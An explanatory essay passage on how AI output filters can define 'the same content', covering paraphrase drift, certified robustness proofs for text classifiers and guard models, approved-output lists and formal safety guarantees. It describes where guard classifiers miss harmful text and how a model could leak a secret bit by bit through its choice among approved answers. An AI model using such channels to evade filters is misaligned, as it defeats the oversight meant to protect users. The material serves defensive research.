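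In logic, mutual entailment is the same relation as sameness of truth conditions. In practice a language model judges it, and "entails" means something like "a reader would normally infer". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to find questions for which a model makes up its answers. They sampled several answers to the same question and put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other in the context of the question. They then computed the entropy of the groups,

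H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. If a model gives one answer in ten wordings, H is zero. If it gives ten different answers, H is high and the model is probably guessing.

To save time, the software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, which works if the relation is transitive. Suppose a model judges A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A to C, and the three answers are equally likely. If A comes first, the groups are {A, B} and {C}, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. If B comes first, all three answers join one group and the entropy is zero. An occasional error of this kind hardly matters in a statistic used only to flag unreliable answers, but it matters more in a filter, where the order of comparison would determine whether C was forbidden.

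Defining sameness as interchangeability for a stated purpose avoids the problem if the purpose assigns each text x a result f(x), such as the list of tests that a piece of code passes. Two texts are then equivalent if f(x) = f(y), a relation that is always reflexive, symmetric and transitive. The difficulty is choosing f. Xin and NVIDIA disagreed about whether a mathematics problem with new numbers is still the same problem because they had different purposes. Some useful relations based on a purpose also aren't symmetric. Under the functional definition of semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues used, a general problem can prepare a model for a special case even when the special case would help little with the general problem.

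The definition of equivalence that best fits "never reveal" is based on what a text enables its receiver to do. Two texts are equivalent for Dana at a given moment if reading either would enable Dana to do the same things. This definition handles French, letter shifts and private codes without special rules, because a text Dana can't read doesn't change what Dana can do. It also handles "Yes, on Friday", which is equivalent to the full sentence only if Dana has just asked about a party. Deciding whether two texts are equivalent would require an accurate model of Dana. If the receiver is a computer that runs whatever it reads, no general method can decide equivalence, because Turing showed that no general method can decide whether a program will stop.

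A rule against revealing something doesn't need a relation as strong as equivalence. "The party is on Friday and lunch is at noon" isn't equivalent to "The party is on Friday", because it gives Dana more information, but the rule must forbid it too. The rule needs the relation "y lets Dana do at least as much as x". This relation is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric, so a closed set that contains a sentence must contain every more informative sentence but needn't contain vaguer ones. This resolves the earlier worry about "Something is happening on Friday", which gives Dana less information than the original. A set closed in this way still doesn't account for two messages that are harmless separately but reveal the secret when Dana combines them.

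### Why close paraphrases can end far apart

Many systems replace all four definitions with a similarity threshold. They treat two texts as equivalent if, for example, the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.9. This relation is reflexive, symmetric and easy to compute, but it isn't transitive.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, each treated as an arrow. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 25.8 degrees. If every rewriting turns the arrow by that angle in the same direction, the angles add up, and after four rewritings the arrow is about 103 degrees from the original, which makes the similarity negative. If each rewriting instead turns the arrow by that angle in a random direction, the expected similarity to the original after n rewritings is 0.9ⁿ.

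| Steps at similarity 0.9 | Similarity to the original, all in one direction | Expected similarity, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 4 | −0.23 | 0.66 |

The similarity of −0.23 is the geometrical worst case, which matters here because closure has to hold for every chain. Real paraphrases won't usually line up like this, and many embedding models give positive scores even to unrelated texts. With random steps, the similarity falls more slowly, to an expected value of about 0.1 after 22 steps. Raising the threshold to 0.99 doesn't help much, because each step can still turn the arrow by 8.1 degrees, and 13 steps are enough to bring the similarity below −0.23.

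A designer can stop the chain by comparing every text with the original rather than with the previous version. The filter then blocks everything within a fixed distance of a stored sentence. As with a limit on the number of edits, this set isn't closed, because one more step can lead out of it. Alternatively, the designer can divide all texts into cells, for instance by assigning each text to the nearest stored example. This gives a true equivalence relation, but two almost identical texts can fall on opposite sides of a border. Wherever texts vary gradually, the designer has to accept either a relation that isn't transitive or a border that looks arbitrary up close.

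### Texts that models rewrite again and again

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, repeatedly rephrased a text, receiving only the latest version each time. When the software picked each token partly at random (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9), some chains kept drifting while others fell into short cycles. In another test, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly translated English sentences into French and back. The sentences often settled early, and some alternated between two nearly identical versions.

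If a model always takes the most likely token and each text has a maximum length, a chain of texts must eventually repeat itself, because there are only finitely many texts and each determines the next. The chain could still pass through an extremely large number of texts before repeating. The observed cycles are more informative because the chain keeps returning to the same few sentences, which means it has stopped drifting.

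The similarity graphs in the same work need more careful reading because they compare each version with the one just before it, on eight measures. A chain could score 0.9 at every step and still end far from the original. To find out whether the content survived, a reader has to compare the last version with the first.

Translation through several languages gives errors more chances to build up. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) translates a document through a set of other languages in shuffled order and back into its own, then repeats the process with the result. An English document sent through three other languages is translated four times per round. If several models are available, the software picks one at random for each translation. In the experiments, distortion accumulated over the rounds, by an amount that depended on the languages and the complexity of the chain, and careful prompting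 could reduce it.

*Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) gives the example of a sentence translated through three round trips between Turkish and English. "Futbolcu Başkan'ın ayağına gelir" literally means "The footballer comes to the President's foot", an idiom for going to see someone in person. Its meaning moved further from the original in the later rounds, as might be expected with an idiom. Some sentences degraded quickly whichever system translated them, and some rounds degraded the meaning more than others because of the model or language involved. The researchers therefore adjusted their quality scores for both effects, since an average rate of drift would hide this variation.

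Small losses add up over repeated paraphrasing, even when each paraphrase is good. If a model preserves the content 98% of the time, its errors are independent and no later step repairs them, the content survives 20 successive paraphrases about 67% of the time. A set that includes every paraphrase a model returns for any of its members would therefore contain many texts that no longer carry the forbidden content, and blocking those texts would be a false alarm.

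### A rule that names paraphrase

Many thousands of people follow a US rule at work that requires them to mark any paraphrase of classified information like its source, so the rule applies however the information is reworded. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) calls this derivative classification, and federal regulations still relied on the order in May 2025. One of these regulations, used by the Tennessee Valley Authority and reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Derivative classification*, repeats the order's proviso that plain copying doesn't count. A copy already carries the original's markings, so nobody has to make a new judgement about it.

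The rule applies however many times a text is rewritten, because each person who rewrites a marked paraphrase has the same duty. The duty depends on the information a text contains, so a summary that leaves out all the classified facts isn't classified, however many sentences it shares with the source. Officials can also check a text against a classification guide, which lists the facts that need protection. Because the guide is a fixed point of comparison, a series of small wording changes can't gradually change what the rule covers.

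The order also covers a case that closure under rewriting misses. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal something secret that they don't reveal separately.

None of this defines sameness of meaning, which the order leaves to people to judge. It requires anyone who applies derivative markings to be trained at least every two years, with an emphasis on avoiding over-classification. Anyone who misses the training loses the authority to apply the markings until they complete it, unless they get a waiver. ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020), based partly on a lawyer's own cases, reports that many people with security clearances had never heard of derivative classification or couldn't explain it. Until shortly before the article was published, the Defense Department body that ran much of the Pentagon's personnel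 security hadn't trained its own employees in it.

Trained readers are also slow. If a chatbot gives ten million answers a day and a person needs one minute to judge each, checking them all would take about 21,000 people working eight hours a day.

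## Formal guarantees that have been tried for text

Researchers have proved several results about programs that classify text. A single proof can cover more texts than people could ever read, but each applies only to an exactly defined set, and many ordinary rewritings fall outside it. Other researchers try to avoid this limit by restricting a system to text approved in advance, or by writing rules about a text's effects instead of its wording.

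### Listed synonyms

Suppose a classifier reads a message of 20 words, and a list gives eight possible substitutes for each word. The message then has 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 billion billion. Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, showed how to prove that a classifier gives the right verdict on every such version without running it on each one. They used interval bound propagation, which researchers had developed for images:

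1. The classifier represents each word as a list of numbers. For each position in the text, the software finds the smallest and largest value of each number among the original word and its substitutes.
2. From these ranges, it calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network's first layer could produce.
3. It does the same for each later layer, using the ranges from the layer before, until it has bounds on the final output.
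4. If even the worst output within those bounds gives the right verdict, the verdict is right for every version.

Suppose a toy classifier uses two numbers per word: (0.8, 0.3) for "party", (0.9, 0.1) for "celebration" and (0.6, 0.4) for "bash". The ranges are 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4. If a unit doubles the first number and adds the second, the method puts its output between 1.3 and 2.2. The three words give 1.9, 1.9 and 1.6. If the classifier blocks anything above 1.5, it blocks all three, but the method can't prove this because it also allows for a word at (0.6, 0.1), which would give 1.3 but isn't on the list.

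This slack grows from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues reduced it by training the network to have tighter bounds. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), which also covers substituted characters, starts from a more precise shape, a simplex, which for three words is a triangle with a word at each corner. A weighted sum is lowest and highest at the corners, so the toy unit's range shrinks to between 1.6 and 1.9, and the proof succeeds.

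Interval bounds still don't work well for deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they grow exponentially with depth and were too loose to certify anything about BERT. The paper's own method reached 90.6% certified robustness on Yelp reviews and 76.5% on IMDb film reviews.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, explain that many researchers now use randomised smoothing for larger models. This method classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the majority verdict, which gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. But the random changes can make a classifier less accurate. One smoothing method, SAFER, gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* attributes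 this drop to substitutions that linked many words with unrelated meanings. A filter that matches every synonym of a synonym also links unrelated words.

These proofs cover only the versions that the list can produce. They don't cover a sentence with a different word order, an extra word or a phrase in place of a single word, so the guarantee for "The party is on Friday" doesn't extend to "Keep Friday evening free." The list can also include replacements that change the meaning. Jia and colleagues found that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. As with pattern filters, the developer has to write the list in advance.

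### Boxes around paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues looked for guarantees that would extend to paraphrases. Their main example is a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when someone asks, as new laws require. A small classifier is used to detect such questions, which people can phrase in many ways, such as "Are you a robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?" The researchers used 6,800 sentences for this task, and 2,917 medical and non-medical questions for a chatbot that should avoid giving medical advice.

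For each sentence that the classifier should catch, the method has four steps:

1. A program makes altered versions, for example with typing errors, missing words or a complete rephrasing.
2. An embedding model turns the sentence and its altered versions into points. In the main experiments, the classifier received 30 numbers for each.
3. The software rotates the axes to line up with the directions in which the points vary most. It then draws the smallest box along those axes that contains all the points. Without the rotation, the box would usually include more empty space.
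4. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same verdict at every point in the box.

The proof covers every point in the box, including the points of paraphrases that nobody generated. However, it applies only to the small classifier, not to the embedding model that maps each paraphrase to a point.

This leads to what Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. Most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can work backwards from a box to a list of the sentences in it. They also use the term for mismatches in meaning, such as when an embedding model puts two sentences with different meanings close together.

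Because of the gap, a successful proof may cover hardly any real sentences, so Casadio and colleagues report two percentages. Verifiability is the share of regions in which the proof succeeds, and generalisability is the share of newly altered sentences that fall inside any region. The table gives both for a classifier without special training, with ERAN as the verifier.

| Questions | Regions | Regions verified | New variants inside |
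|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Tiny cube around each sentence (side 0.01) | 88.7% | 1.95% |
| Identity | Larger cube around each sentence (side 0.1) | 0% | 38.5% |
| Identity | Box around each sentence and its altered versions | 1.8% | 47.7% |
| Identity | One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% |
| Medical | Tiny cube around each sentence (side 0.01) | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Medical | Larger cube around each sentence (side 0.1) | 5.0% | 28.5% |
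| Medical | Box around each sentence and its altered versions | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| Medical | One box for the whole class | 0% | 37.1% |

The tiny cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless, because they contained only 10 of the 11,209 new variants of the medical questions. Boxes built from altered sentences did better than the larger cubes on both verification and coverage of new variants. For the identity questions, the boxes and the larger cubes had almost the same volume, so the improvement came from the boxes' shape.

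Casadio and colleagues then trained the classifier on the worst points they could find inside each box, and used a more precise verifier, Marabou. The share of boxes verified rose to 45% for the identity questions and 82% for the medical ones. Adding altered sentences to the training data didn't have this effect, and for the medical questions it cut the share that Marabou could verify from 62% to 38%.

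Results also depend heavily on the verifier. On the same medical boxes and the same classifier, one verifier succeeded 29% of the time and another 88%. Some verifiers can't complete a proof when their bounds are too loose, so a failed proof doesn't always mean the classifier makes a mistake somewhere in the box.

The percentages in the last column of the table include variants in every box, even boxes where the proof failed. If the variants were spread evenly and the boxes didn't overlap, the share in verified boxes after the special training would be about 22% for the identity questions and 24% for the medical ones. Simple rules that changed letters or words produced all the new identity variants, so the experiment doesn't show how many free paraphrases of those questions the boxes would contain.

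### When the paraphrases are wrong

A proof about a box can be correct even if some of the sentences in the box don't belong there. When Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask about the chatbot's identity. If a box contains both sentences and the proof succeeds, the classifier is guaranteed to flag the second by mistake. If a box meant for safe texts contained a dangerous one, a successful proof would guarantee that the dangerous text got through.

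Two people checked 290 altered sentences. One judged that 78% of Vicuna's versions of the identity sentences still deserved the same label, and the other judged that 70% did. For the medical sentences, the figures were 88% and 74%. The two often disagreed about which versions deserved the same label. Some failures are easy to recognise, such as "I seem to have misplaced my period" as a rewording of a question about a missed period. Others are subtle. Both people thought two questions about computers with feelings were close in meaning, but only the original was about what the chatbot was.

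Training a classifier for provable consistency also increases false alarms. In a later experiment that included Vicuna's paraphrases, the classifier's detection rate on altered identity questions rose from 72% to 95%. But the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 81%, and with a larger embedding model it fell to 58%.

### Proofs about guard classifiers

Casadio and colleagues' classifier had around 10,000 parameters, while a guard model can have billions. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, made the calculation manageable by verifying only the last step of a guard. They trained three guards to recognise harmful text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each guard turns a text into a list of numbers x and gives it the score

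f(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The guard flags the text if its score is above a threshold τ.

To test a box, the software needs only the point with the lowest score. The function σ always rises with z, so this is the point with the lowest z. Each number xᵢ contributes its own term wᵢxᵢ, so the software can minimise the terms separately. It takes the lower end of the range, lᵢ, if the weight is positive and the upper end, uᵢ, if the weight is negative. The lowest value is therefore

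z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If σ(z_min) is above τ, the guard flags every point in the box. Otherwise the box contains a point that the guard would pass.

Suppose a guard has weights of 2 and −1, a constant of −1 and a threshold of 0.5. If the first number ranges from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 3, the lowest-scoring point in the box is (1, 3). Its z is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 and its score is 0.12, so the guard doesn't flag the whole box. If the second number ranges only from 0 to 0.5, the lowest score is 0.62 and the guard flags every point. The calculation is exact, and it is fast even for thousands of numbers.

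Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the points for 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen. They tried one large box and several smaller ones for each guard, with an ordinary threshold and a more cautious one. They found at least one failing point in every arrangement.

A failing point may not correspond to any text, and the researchers had no way to turn one back into words, so they checked the texts they had used to build the boxes. For all three guards, some of these texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold. This shows that the guards missed real texts, but it also makes the proof less informative. A box drawn around a missed text must contain a failing point, so running the guard on the 10,000 texts would have been enough to predict the result for the single large boxes.

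The boxes also describe harmful text only roughly. Kezins and colleagues tested them on 100 new harmful texts and 100 harmless ones. The large box for Llama contained only 23% of the harmful texts, which the researchers attribute to the model spreading harmful content over a wide region. Part of the reason may be how many values must fall within range. Llama 3.1 8B represents a text with 4,096 numbers, and each number for a new text has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 values that defined the test box. If the numbers were independent, only about 44% of new texts would be inside the range on all of them.

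The 100 harmless texts give little information about false alarms. Kezins and colleagues report that 89% of the test texts in the Llama box were harmful, which works out to 23 harmful texts and about three harmless ones.

They also tried a probabilistic method, fitting Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) to the points for harmful texts and calculating how much of each distribution lay above the threshold. The table compares this coverage with the guards' results on the 100 new harmful texts.

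| Guard | Harmful texts caught, ordinary threshold | Coverage, ordinary threshold | Coverage, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |

Coverage is a share of the fitted distribution, and the distributions for Llama and BERT don't seem to fit real texts well. If only 80% of harmful texts scored above Llama's threshold, the chance that all 100 test texts would do so is about 1 in 5 billion. The fit for Llama ignored correlations between the numbers because estimating them all would have taken far more texts. GPT-2 had the highest coverage at the ordinary threshold even though it was the least accurate guard. At the cautious threshold, BERT had perfect coverage but flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts, while GPT-2 flagged 83.

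Like the proofs about boxes, these calculations begin at the last layer. Rewording a text changes the numbers that reach that layer, and the method does not limit the size of that change. The verdict changes that Pinneri and Louizos measured under paraphrase could therefore occur even in a guard whose boxes had all passed.

### Approved outputs

A provider can get a much stronger guarantee by deciding in advance everything the system may say, which Glukhov and colleagues describe as a very restrictive form of syntactic filtering. Suppose that Dana's colleagues write 1,000 answers for the office chatbot, and software blocks any output that doesn't exactly match one of them. Nobody needs to predict how the model might reword the secret, because an unlisted paraphrase, translation or encoding never reaches Dana.

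Limiting a chatbot to a fixed list of answers makes it less useful. With 1,000 answers, it can give the canteen's opening hours, but it can't draft an email or explain an unexpected error message. Even "Yes" can reveal the secret in reply to some questions, so adding answers helps only if someone checks each one together with the questions it might follow.

The colleagues could also restrict what Dana may ask. Glukhov et al. note that the model would then work as a large lookup table, and a provider could in principle check every combination of input and output. With 1,000 permitted questions and 1,000 answers, there are a million pairs. At a minute each, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to check them. A conversation with two questions and two answers has a trillion possibilities.

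Even a fully checked list can carry hidden information. If a sender can choose freely among N outputs, each message can convey up to

log₂ N

bits to a receiver who has a codebook, like the one for remarks about lunch. A refusal counts as one of the N outputs, and so does silence if the receiver notices it. Over k messages, the limit is k log₂ N bits.

| Approved outputs | Bits per message | Messages needed for a 128-bit key |
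|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Impossible |
| 2 | 1 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 7 |

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that only a system with a single permitted output is guaranteed to convey nothing, in line with their invariance theorem. This is a worst case, in which the model has the secret and can choose freely among the answers, and the receiver knows the code. If ordinary software picks the answer by a fixed rule that depends only on Dana's question, the choice conveys nothing about the party.

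The limit is still useful because a designer can lower it by allowing fewer approved answers or fewer messages, which reduces the hidden information a system can send, whatever code the receiver uses. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have suggested a stricter version for problems with exact solutions, in which the system must prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then choose only between giving that answer and declining, which conveys at most one bit. Few questions in ordinary language have an answer with only one correct wording, so a chatbot would also need a standard form for each answer.

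### Rules about effects

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the rule to what happens in the world. They argue that testing can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. For example, ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

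A rule about effects treats two texts alike if they have the same effect on Dana in the world model, so if it forbids a text, it also forbids every rewriting that preserves the effect. The difficulty is building a world model that predicts the effect correctly.

This approach is most promising when a computer receives the output. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to avoid certain security flaws. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can decide every case, but a checker can reject any program that doesn't come with a valid proof that it meets the specification. Checking such a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker may reject some good programs, but it won't accept a bad one as long as the specification and the world model are right.

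When the receiver is a person, a formal guarantee requires a model of that person. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, which contains a set of ways the person might behave without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier must then show that the rule holds for all of them.

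A larger set of possible Danas makes the guarantee safer but the chatbot less useful. If the set includes a Dana who might know any private code, the invariance theorem applies and the chatbot can't safely output anything. If it includes only a Dana who reads English and French, the chatbot can output plenty, but the guarantee may fail if Dana also reads German.

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI raise the same difficulty for persuasion and manipulation. The effects of a text depend on its readers, and nobody has shown how to build a model of human psychology that is cautious enough to trust but still permits useful text. Some critics also find the case for the approach inconsistent. Its supporters argue that current AI systems urgently need guarantees, but their arguments that guarantees are feasible rely on well-understood areas that exclude natural language.

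Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. Dalrymple and colleagues add that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also propose including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one error in 1,000 messages, this lower limit is 37% after 1,000 messages, so a model of Dana would have to be extremely reliable to support a guarantee for a busy chatbot.

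Supporters and critics of formal guarantees disagree less about chatbots than the dispute suggests. Some supporters accept that natural language is too open-ended to specify safety formally, and recommend the approach for areas such as power grids and supply chains. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss two ways to avoid defining harmful advice directly. One is to forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, which requires a reliable way to find out what the AI believes. The other is to use a simpler measure that usually tracks harm, but the measure may stop doing so once a capable system starts optimising for it.

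Some rules about effects don't need a model of the reader. Dalrymple et al. suggest defining safety for a whole system when it is too hard to define for one component. Glukhov et al. adapt access control for this purpose, with rules about which data and tools a model can use on behalf of which users. Dana's colleagues could have the office software remove the party from the calendar before the chatbot answers Dana. If the chatbot has no other source, its answers can't depend on the party, so it can't reveal the secret in any wording, language or code. The software would also have to remove related records, such as a room booking or a cake order, that could reveal the party. Access control helps much less when the model learned the forbidden information in training, because the model itself then contains it.
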